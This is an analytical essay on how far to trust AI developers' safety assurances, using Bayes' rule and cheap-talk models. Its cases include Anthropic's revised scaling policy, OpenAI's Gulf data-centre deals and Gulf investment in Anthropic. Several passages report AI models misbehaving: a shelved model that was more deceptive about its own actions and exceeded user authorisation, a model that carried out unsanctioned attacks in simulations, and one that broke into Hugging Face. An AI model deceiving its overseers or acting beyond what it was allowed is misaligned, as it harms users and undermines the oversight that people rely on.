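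### Moving the threshold

An assessor also has to decide how much risk is too much. Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy set this limit in advance. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that dropped the unilateral commitment.

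Anthropic gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and had not imposed similar limits on everyone. One company might also be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that says security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

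The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds public goals for safety, which the company calls nonbinding and grades itself on. It also adds outside review of the company's risk reports in some circumstances, though in February Anthropic's models did not yet require that review.

These reasons may well be right. A pause by one company might achieve little if the others carried on. Anthropic also considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, as a company that only wanted to look good might have done, but rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

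But Anthropic had a large interest in the answer, since a pause would have lost it customers and helped its competitors. It also treated uncertainty differently when caution was likely to be more burdensome. When it could not tell whether its models had reached an earlier threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway and later described their cost as reasonable. At the higher levels, where the safeguards might have been impossible and the old policy could have required a pause, it changed the policy. Either an honest weighing of the tradeoffs or motivated reasoning could produce this pattern. Outsiders can't tell which it was, and people inside the company may not be able to either.

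Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. That last conclusion goes too far, because the policy did push Anthropic to build safeguards it might otherwise have delayed. But a limit that a company can rewrite is weakest when keeping to it would be most expensive. The same would be true of a security condition that a developer set for its own data centre abroad.

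### Publishing the best result

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published number is accurate. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard Meta had used for Llama 4 let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models competed on the same leaderboard, but they disclose this, and the statistical problem is easy to check.

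Suppose that 27 versions of a model are equally good and that their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be, on average, about 20 points above that version's true level. Readers can correct for this only if they know about all 27 versions. A company that commissioned several security reviews of a site and published only the most favourable one would mislead readers in the same way.

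Readers can seldom compare a developer's result with anyone else's. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only developers or only outsiders had reported a result. Both had reported results for 180 pairs. For these, developers gave none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and outsiders gave only 16.6% of them on average.

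*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers evidence against a large overall distortion. It compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading developers publicise with those on benchmarks the developers don't publicise. The models did only slightly better on the publicised ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. So developers may exaggerate particular results without misleading people much about how capable their models are in general. This is reassuring about models, which outsiders can test on dozens of benchmarks after release, but not about data centres, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

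### Hiring and leaving

Outside assessors may also have an interest in the success of an AI company, such as a former employer. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the pool of qualified people is so small that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would probably be impractical.

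A company's team can become more favourable to deals without anyone changing their mind. People who think a Gulf data centre is reckless are less likely to apply to the company building it, and employees who argue against it and lose have a reason to leave. The experiments don't capture this effect because they assigned people to sides at random, so people in real companies may be more biased than the participants were. The effect is hard to measure from outside a company because people leave jobs for many reasons.

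### Reputation and inside knowledge

Developers also have reasons to be accurate. A company whose assurances turn out to be false may lose customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2021) ran a version of the coin jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

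Concern for reputation works best as a check on judgement when people soon find out who was right. Users could compare the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard with the one they could download, and Meta faced accusations of manipulation. The diversion of chips or the theft of model weights may stay secret for years, and the executives who approved the deal may have left by then. As Moore and colleagues point out, even a severe penalty has limited force when it is distant and uncertain, while a client's wishes are immediate. Concern for reputation also deters lying more than it corrects sincere errors, because people who believe their assessment see no danger in publishing it.

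Insiders do know the most. Reuel and colleagues accept that only developers can report authoritatively on matters such as the sources of their training data and the cost of their infrastructure. Outsiders often know less partly because developers limit their access and give them little time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like" privileges inside their companies, but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already arisen over what the evaluators may publish.

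However, knowing more does not protect people from bias. In the motorcycle experiments, both sides read the same 27 pages and still reached different conclusions. A developer's staff are the best source for specific facts about a site, such as who holds the keys, what the last inspection found and which weaknesses worry them. Their overall verdict that the risk is low depends much more on how they weighed those facts, which is where the experiments found bias.

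## How much an interested assurance should change your mind

The value of a developer's assurance that a deal is safe depends on how much more often the developer would give it for a safe deal than for an unsafe one. If the developer would give it about equally often in both cases, the assurance carries almost no information, even if it is sincere. A listener can calculate how much to change their mind with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence.

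### A worked example

Suppose 20% of deals of a certain kind carry a serious risk to national security. The developer calls 95% of the safe deals and 80% of the risky ones "safe", and warns about the rest. These figures are invented because nobody has a record of enough deals to measure them.

Out of 1,000 hypothetical deals, 800 are safe and 200 are risky. The developer gives assurances about 760 of the safe deals and 160 of the risky ones, and warns about the other 40 of each. So 160 of its 920 assurances, or about 17%, are about risky deals. An assurance should therefore lower a listener's estimate of the risk only from 20% to about 17%, while a warning should raise it to 50%.

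Now suppose an independent assessor clears 90% of the safe deals and 20% of the risky ones. That comes to 720 safe deals and 40 risky ones, so about 5% of the cleared deals are risky.

The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable a statement is if one hypothesis is true as it is if the other is. The developer's assurance is only about 1.2 times as probable for a safe deal as for a risky one (95 divided by 80), while the assessor's is 4.5 times as probable (90 divided by 20). Multiplying the starting odds of four to one in favour of safety by these ratios gives 4.75 to one after the developer's assurance and 18 to one after the assessor's. The assessor clears slightly fewer safe deals than the developer does, so its assurance is stronger evidence only because it is more willing to object to risky ones.

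| Statement | How often about safe deals | How often about risky deals | Chance of serious risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer says "safe" | 95% | 80% | 17% |
| Developer warns | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Assessor says "safe" | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Assessor warns | 10% | 80% | 67% |
| Developer warns, when warnings also pay | 15% | 30% | 33% |

The last row covers a developer that gains from warnings, perhaps because they make its technology look powerful or hurt a competitor. If it warns about an extra ten deals in every hundred, whether or not they are risky, a warning should raise your estimate of the risk to 33% instead of 50%. Its assurances should change your estimate about as little as before.

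The calculation works the same way whether the developer lies about the risky deals or sincerely misjudges them. A listener only needs a rough idea of how often the developer would call a risky deal safe. If it would do so 50% of the time instead of 80%, its assurance would lower the listener's estimate of the risk to 12%.

The starting figure should be the share of announced deals that are risky. If 200 of a developer's 1,000 deals were risky and it dropped half of those before anyone heard of them, 100 of the remaining 900 would be risky, or 11%. So a signed deal can be mildly reassuring, but only about risks that would have led the company to walk away.

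### Cheap talk

The Bayes example takes the developer's habits as given. Economists have also asked what a biased speaker would choose to say to a listener who knows about the bias. They call statements cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making them and the listener cannot check them. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much such talk can convey when the two sides' interests are similar but not identical.

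Their model can describe a data centre whose safety is a number from 0, the most dangerous, to 1, the safest, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows the number. The listener wants to believe the true figure, while the developer wants the listener to believe a figure that is higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between what the listener believes and what that side wants the listener to believe. With a bias of 0.05, a developer whose site has a true safety of 0.50 wants the listener to believe it is 0.55.

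The developer can't credibly report an exact figure here. If the listener believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.05 to each one. The listener would learn to subtract 0.05, so the developer would add 0.10, and so on. Crawford and Sobel proved that the developer can credibly report only which of a few broad ranges the site falls in. It doesn't exaggerate by a whole range because that would usually raise the listener's estimate higher than the developer wants.

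A listener who hears a range will guess its midpoint. The borders between ranges must be set so that a developer whose site lies exactly on one is equally willing to report the range above or the range below. That developer wants the listener to believe the border plus the bias, so this figure must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each range longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.2 here.

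If there are three ranges and the first has length x, then x + (x + 0.2) + (x + 0.4) = 1, so x is 0.133 and the cuts fall at 0.133 and 0.467. With four ranges, the first would need a length of −0.05, so three is the most the developer can use.

| Message | True safety of the site | Listener's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Middling" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "Safe" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

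The message "safe" covers more than half of all sites, including some below the middle of the scale, while "dangerous" covers a range a quarter as long. A biased developer's bad news is therefore more precise than its good news. Even so, the three messages cut the listener's average squared error by 81%.

The messages get less useful as the bias grows. With a bias of 0.2 there are only two ranges, and the developer admits danger only for the worst tenth of sites. The first range has length (1 − 4 × bias) ÷ 2, which is positive only when the bias is below 0.25. At 0.25 or more, there is only one range, so the listener learns nothing.

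A developer's bias probably differs from one risk to another. Theft of model weights would hurt the developer as well as the country, so its statements about physical security may be informative. The developer loses much less if a partner diverts chips to China, so its bias about that risk is likely to be larger. In the extreme case, the developer wants approval however dangerous the site is. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example of this kind, in which the speaker always wants the same decision and talk conveys no information.

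Comparisons can be more credible than assurances. Wolitzky describes a seller who wants to sell one of two goods and doesn't care which. The seller can truthfully say which is better, and in the example this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. A developer that wants a foreign data centre but has no preference between two countries could likewise be credible when it says which is safer. It would lose that credibility if one country offered cheaper electricity.

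*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) summarises laboratory studies in which people conveyed less as their interests diverged from the listener's, but often more than the theory predicts. The paper also tested eight language models as speakers. They mostly stated the true figure plus their bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it to recover the true figure. A developer's staff may also be more candid than a calculating speaker. But outsiders don't know the size of their bias, and staff who have persuaded themselves that a site is safe no longer know the true figure.

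### When silence is bad news

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to evidence that a speaker can hide but cannot fake. Statements that a speaker can falsify, but only at a cost, fall in between. A securities filing is one example, because investors can sue over it. Even a small cost may help the listener a lot. In the model of *Truth and Deception* (2026), reports become fully informative when lying costs are small but greater than zero, though a real listener would have to guess how much a lie costs the speaker.

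The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom found, in separate 1981 papers, that listeners should treat silence as bad news when evidence can't be faked. Suppose an inspector grades every site from 1 to 5, with each grade equally common, and the developer may publish the grade or say nothing. A developer with a 5 will publish it. The unpublished grades then range from 1 to 4 and average 2.5, so a developer with a 4 does better by publishing too. That leaves grades 1 to 3, which average 2, so a developer with a 3 publishes. The same reasoning leads a developer with a 2 to publish, so a listener who hears nothing can conclude that the grade is 1.

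This reasoning fails if listeners can't tell whether a grade exists. Suppose that only half of the sites have been inspected, and that a developer cannot prove it has no grade. Developers with a 1 or a 2 can then hide among those with nothing to publish. Sites whose developers stay silent would have an average grade of about 2.6, only a little below the overall average of 3, so these developers gain by staying silent. In 29% of silent cases, the developer is hiding a bad grade.

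Outsiders usually don't know which security reviews a developer has commissioned, and the developer may have honest reasons for staying silent. Anthropic's promise to disclose each redaction in its risk reports therefore has some value, because readers learn that something is missing. A developer would help outsiders more by announcing an inspection before it began, because they would then know to expect a result.

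The theory also requires listeners to be suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. In the paper's 2015 version, receivers drew better conclusions when the researchers showed them how often senders with each quality score had disclosed it.

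The public gets almost no such feedback about AI deals, so the laboratory result probably understates how easily a developer can benefit from saying nothing.

### Choosing among experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree about something the layperson doesn't understand. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of the expert's competence, the expert's interests and biases, and the expert's track record.

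Arguments help a layperson judge an assurance even when they can't follow all the technical details. Goldman suggested watching how experts handle each other's objections, since an expert who keeps answering them well may know more. A developer that responds to a specific worry about chip diversion with a specific safeguard deserves more credit than one that keeps saying it takes security seriously. But quick, confident answers can also come from practice in debating.

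Agreement counts as evidence only if the people who agree would have spoken up had the claim been false. Goldman gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word, however many followers there are.

The same problem arises when a developer, its cloud supplier and the owner of a data centre all declare the site safe. If each company had judged the site independently, with the same error rates as the developer in the Bayes example, their three assurances would lower your estimate of the risk from 20% to 13%. But they profit from the same deal and probably rely on the same inspection, so the second and third assurances may add almost nothing to the first.

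Credentials and the opinions of other professionals are evidence of competence. Frontier developers employ excellent security engineers, whom outsiders have good reason to trust on how an attack works. But the engineers' credentials are much weaker evidence that the company will publish what they find.

Knowing the interests of two opposing experts is most useful when one has more reason to be biased than the other. If a developer defends a deal and its competitor attacks it, both may be biased, and the listener has to rely on the other tests.

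Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. Laypeople who can't judge an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Claims about chips can sometimes be checked in a similar way. Huang long insisted that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, but he has since dropped that claim, and this counts against his later assurances. The security of foreign data centres is harder to judge this way, because a year without a known theft could mean good security or a theft that went undetected.

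### Judging a claim by its speaker

One objection is that considering who gives an assurance is a fallacy. Logic textbooks warn against rejecting a claim because of who makes it, known as the ad hominem argument, since a claim can be true no matter who profits from it.

The objection is right about arguments that everyone can examine, such as Huang's policy case for selling Nvidia's chips to China. Critics should answer that case with evidence about what Chinese companies buy and build, instead of pointing to Nvidia's revenue.

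But a developer that says "our inspectors found no serious weakness" is asking the public to take its word, without giving an argument to examine. Courts treat testimony and argument differently. A lawyer may question a witness about money received from one side, because the jury depends on the witness's account of what happened. The lawyers are openly paid too, but the judge still has to decide whether their legal arguments are sound.

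Many assurances combine reasoning that outsiders can check with facts they have to take on trust. Suppose a developer says that a site is secure because its own staff hold the encryption keys and the chips won't run without them. Outside engineers can judge whether this arrangement would stop a thief. But they have to take the developer's word that its staff hold the keys, so the developer's interest matters for that part.

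When a company has a stake in a deal, listeners also have reason to ask what its argument leaves out and to read its critics. But the stake isn't a reason to treat the company's assurance as a sign of danger, because even the biased developer's assurance in the Bayes example slightly lowers the estimated risk.

### Which acts were costly enough?

An act that costs the developer money, such as refusing a deal, can be more informative than a statement, but the expense alone is not enough. Dean (2017) explains in *Cheap Talk* that costly signals keep speakers honest because they cost some speakers more than others. A safety advertisement costs a careless company as much as a careful one, so it is poor evidence of care. Cancelling a product is better evidence of a problem, because a company that believed its product was safe would gain nothing by giving up the sales.

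OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within what the user had authorised and the other about reporting its own actions.

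OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came just before the company's developer conference, and that users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the announcement as hype, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. OpenAI also confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. A company seeking publicity would more likely have boasted about the model's abilities than admitted that the model deceived people, so the test results were probably as bad as OpenAI said.

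OpenAI's losses were limited, however, because it planned to use the same base model for later versions and could still benefit from the training. The earlier GPT-6 Astra was also already on the market, although the UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

The cancellation suggests that OpenAI will sometimes speak up about a risky model, which makes its assurances about other models somewhat more credible. It is weaker support for OpenAI's assurances about its deals, because a deceptive model could have embarrassed the company within weeks of release, probably much sooner than diverted chips would.

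An earlier pause is weaker evidence. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks to improve security and monitoring, and held back certain larger runs for longer. Even a fairly careless company might have done the same after such a public failure.

Anthropic at first insisted, in August, that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would be delayed by at least six weeks for the company's next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic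 also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic had already told investors about what was apparently a delay he mentions. Its share prospectus disclosed that the company had put off pretraining for more than a month to guard against weight theft, and warned that safety measures might hurt its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

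It is harder to tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the next weeks refining those models anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

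The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on the technology. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it has its own reasons to find the step inadequate, but it also welcomed the essay as a move in the right direction.

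The group expected more from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. If Anthropic kept waiting 14 days as AI research became automated, the median delay would be about two weeks for full automation of that research and four weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, which checks the calculation but not the model's assumptions.

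These estimates measure the public's gain from slower progress, not Anthropic's loss. A delay could lose a company customers even if it did nothing to slow AI. But if Anthropic's research hardly slowed, its commercial loss was probably smaller than six lost weeks would suggest, which makes the delay weaker evidence of how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

The delay is stronger evidence about Anthropic's security. The company told investors that its protection against weight theft did not yet meet its own higher standard for its next model. It had little reason to say this unless it was true, so the admission should count for more than a general assurance that its models are safe from thieves.

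## What developers said about Gulf data centres and Gulf money

In May 2025 OpenAI announced a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi and promised access to secure AI. Ten months later Iranian missiles and drones damaged other data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic's dealings with the Gulf have mostly involved investors seeking to buy its shares. It turned away Saudi investors on security grounds in 2024, then took money from Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Enough is public about both companies to compare what they said with what they stood to gain, what evidence they offered and what happened next.

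Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, oversees G42, the firm building Stargate UAE, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). He also chairs MGX, a fund that G42 and the sovereign investor Mubadala launched in 2024. MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported. So when OpenAI calls a G42 site secure, it is vouching for a partner overseen by the chairman of one of its own shareholders.

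### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presented the campus as the first deal in a programme for foreign governments, "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". Its only assurance about security was that OpenAI was helping allies gain access to transformative AI "responsibly and securely". Chris Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, spoke of innovating within "democratic rails" in an interview for Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*. The Emirates are a federation of hereditary monarchies, so any democratic constraints would have to come from the American companies and the conditions Washington set.

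OpenAI stood to gain a great deal from the agreement, which provided for a one-gigawatt cluster, with the first 200 megawatts due to run in 2026, and Emirati investment in OpenAI's data centres in the United States. The Emirates would also make ChatGPT available nationwide. OpenAI wanted ten such partnerships in the programme's first phase and was about to send an executive around Asia to discuss more of them. Admitting to a serious danger in Abu Dhabi could therefore have hurt other negotiations too.

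The announcement offered no evidence for the phrase about security and didn't mention a threat, a safeguard or anyone who had assessed the site. OpenAI pointed to its "close coordination" with the US government. That would have been stronger evidence if the government had finished a review, but five months later officials still hadn't authorised the chips or settled the security terms. A developer with a badly protected site could have published the same announcement, so readers learned almost nothing from it about how safe this site was.

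Companies have good reasons to keep security plans out of press releases, but OpenAI could have listed the kinds of danger it had considered without helping an attacker. Naming missile strikes, for example, would not have helped Iran, which could already tell that a ten-square-mile campus was within range of its missiles.

### Missiles and a change of plan

In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and that Amazon's services there were still disrupted in September. A Chinese account, *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (凤凰网, 2026), adds that a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged. Also in March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared the regional operations of 18 American technology companies legitimate targets,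 including those of Oracle and Cisco, both partners in Stargate UAE.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target. A map in the video showed the site next to Al Dhafra Air Base, where the United States stations aircraft.

By September the Emirates were redesigning the whole five-gigawatt project, of which Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, relied on six unnamed people, including a US official and a Western diplomat. Officials were planning to spread most of the computing over several sites, put some of it underground, and protect it with interceptors and electronic jamming. They were also considering blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling. Two of the sources expected the first phase to go ahead at the same site, with better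 protection against air attack. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

G42 replied that construction was on schedule and that it continually reviewed the details to meet critical infrastructure standards. This is almost as uninformative as OpenAI's original phrase, since a builder could say it about nearly any ongoing project.

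Splitting up the campus may also increase other risks, because each new site needs its own guards and inspections and is another place from which someone could steal model weights or divert chips. Officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data centres, such as military ones. OpenAI had listed government, energy, healthcare, education and transport among the uses for its tools in the Emirates, but not defence. The military sites may be unrelated to OpenAI's part of the project, but an enemy choosing targets might not distinguish between them.

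Five days after the Reuters report, the Russian agency ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had paused its plans to lease a huge data centre in the Emirates because of the damage to similar sites. The pause is much better evidence of OpenAI's opinion than the announcement was, because a company that needs computing power is unlikely to delay getting it without a serious reason. OpenAI may have had other motives as well, since a tenant can often get a lower rent or a stronger building by hesitating.

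OpenAI could wait partly because most of the money at risk belonged to someone else. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres using satellite images and company statements, thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. It estimates the capital cost of the finished cluster at $37.9 billion. If a missile destroyed the building, OpenAI would lose computing power it had planned to use, but G42 would lose the building and the chips. OpenAI therefore had less reason than an owner to study the danger closely before praising the site.

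### Had anyone named the danger?

OpenAI did not mention war, missiles or drones when it announced the campus in May 2025, although an attack on Abu Dhabi was a known possibility. In January 2022 Houthi forces in Yemen had killed three people there with missiles and drones, and a week later they fired ballistic missiles at Al Dhafra.

It said little more after the attacks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* it published the month after the Iranian video mentions only access controls and inspections for the buildings that host its models. These measures protect against thieves but not ballistic missiles.

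This silence does not prove that OpenAI's interest had distorted its judgement, because outsiders with no stake in the campus also concentrated on other dangers. The licence conditions Chavez expected in October 2025 covered Chinese technology, logs, audits and inspections, none of which would have protected the campus from a drone attack. Policymakers in Washington had worried for years about G42's ties to China, so people paid more attention to chips leaking from the campus than to attacks on it.

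OpenAI's interest probably affected how long missiles were left out of the risk analysis. An outside analyst who overlooks missiles can add them later without losing anything, but a developer that adds them has to explain to investors, customers and the host government why it is building there.

### Microsoft's more detailed assurance

Microsoft, which is not mainly a developer of frontier models, also partnered with G42 and made a similar promise with much stronger backing. When it announced its investment in G42, it cited the two companies' binding security agreement (Microsoft 2024). In November 2025 Microsoft said the agreement ensures that both companies "meet or exceed U.S. standards" in areas including cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and checks on customers.

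Microsoft also had large interests in the Emirates. It expected to spend $15.2 billion there between 2023 and 2029, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft stressed that the $15.2 billion was "not money raised in the UAE", which answers the worry that an Emirati investor might have influence over it. But a company that has put billions into a country also wants to keep operating there. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sits on G42's board, so he has a duty to look after G42's interests while also leading a company that assures Americans that G42 is behaving properly.

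An executive told Semafor that Microsoft's latest export licence could lead to licences for other American companies and possibly for G42 (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, 2025). Microsoft owns part of G42, so it would also profit from a licence for G42.

Microsoft did give some evidence. It said the Biden administration had granted it licences for the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and the Trump administration for another 60,400. The Commerce Department would know at once if those figures were false. Microsoft also said it had changed the agreement after hearing from members of both parties in Congress. But the agreement is unpublished, so readers cannot tell whether "physical security" goes beyond guards and fences, or whether anyone considered air attack.

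Reports of the March damage concern Amazon's sites, and no public evidence shows that chips have leaked from Microsoft's, so events have neither confirmed nor refuted what Microsoft said. Its record would also be weak support for Stargate UAE, which is planned on a much larger scale. Epoch AI expects the finished Stargate cluster to match about two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in early 2028. An H100 does roughly three times the work of an A100, so the cluster would have nearly 80 times the computing power of all the chips covered by Microsoft's two sets of licences. Safeguards that work for a few carefully watched halls may not work at that size, especially if G42 owns the chips.

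### Back to Abu Dhabi

On 2 November 2026, less than two months after the reported pause, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, government and investment. The main one was a multiyear partnership with G42 and the state oil company, ADNOC, which will use OpenAI's Frontier platform to coordinate AI agents across its operations. OpenAI was seeking a very large new funding round at the time, with help from Middle Eastern investors, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026).

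These agreements are consistent with the pause, since a company can sensibly sell software to an oil producer while it waits for better air defences around a data centre. But they are another reason to doubt OpenAI's next statement about the site. In May 2025 OpenAI wanted a data centre in the Emirates and Emirati money for its American ones. By November 2026 it also had a large state customer there and wanted Gulf investors to help fund OpenAI itself.

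If OpenAI resumes the lease in 2027 and says that the site is now secure, the defences may have improved, or OpenAI may not have wanted to offend the people funding it. Outsiders could tell the difference more easily if OpenAI had published beforehand the improvements it wanted, such as a minimum distance between sites or a limit on how long the computing could be offline after a strike.

### The Saudi money that Anthropic refused

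Anthropic took a public position on Gulf money during the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. FTX had bought shares in Anthropic for $500 million, and in early 2024 its administrators were selling the 8% stake, by then worth more than $1 billion. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, and a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that executives had cited national security, The Block reported.

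Anthropic gave up very little by refusing, so the refusal should not do much to impress a sceptic. The proceeds of the sale were going to FTX's customers. Anthropic's founders had a right to reject buyers but were otherwise not involved in the sale, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. Nobody lost much as long as someone else would pay a similar price, though Anthropic may have annoyed a fund whose money it might have wanted later.

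The reason was also vague. Anonymous sources cited "national security" without saying what Anthropic feared a Saudi shareholder would do. An Emirati investment firm bought shares in the same sale, so Anthropic was evidently not excluding every Gulf monarchy. Yet in 2024 Washington was worried about the Emirates rather than Saudi Arabia, because of G42's links to Chinese companies, though Anthropic may have had good grounds for treating the two countries differently.

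### The July 2025 memo

In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Amodei estimated investors in the region had at least $100 billion to offer and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without their money.

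Amodei accepted that taking Gulf investment would "enrich dictators", but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. The year before, he had published an essay arguing that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

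In the part of the memo that matters for security, Amodei distinguished between taking a state's money and giving it power. He wanted investments that were "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that investors would not gain "leverage" over the company. A fund could profit from its shares but would have no say in what Anthropic built or where. He conceded that the hope of money in future rounds could still give investors "some soft power", and he worried that the largest investments might be hard to get without agreeing to more than a financial stake.

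Amodei also blamed competition, describing a race to the bottom in which companies gain by getting ever closer to the Gulf states, and said he wished Anthropic were not in this position. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2026 for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. The argument may be correct in both cases, since one company's refusal achieves little if its rivals take the money. But every company in a race can make the same argument, so it never gives any of them a reason to stop.

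The memo is still the most informative statement any developer has made about Gulf money. Amodei admitted a weakness in his own plan, and he had no reason to invent one. He did have to persuade some employees who had joined Anthropic for its principles and might object, but they knew the company well and would have noticed if he had pretended the money carried no risk.

### Does the distinction hold?

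Gulf investors have come back to Anthropic several times.

| When | Transaction | Gulf investor | What is known about the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Sale of FTX's shares | An Emirati investment firm | Shares from an 8% stake |
| September 2025 | $13 billion round | Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic called the fund a "significant" investor |
| February 2026 | $30 billion round | MGX, one of several co-leaders | Earlier talks were about hundreds of millions of dollars |
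| May 2026 | $65 billion round | MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority | Both added to earlier stakes |

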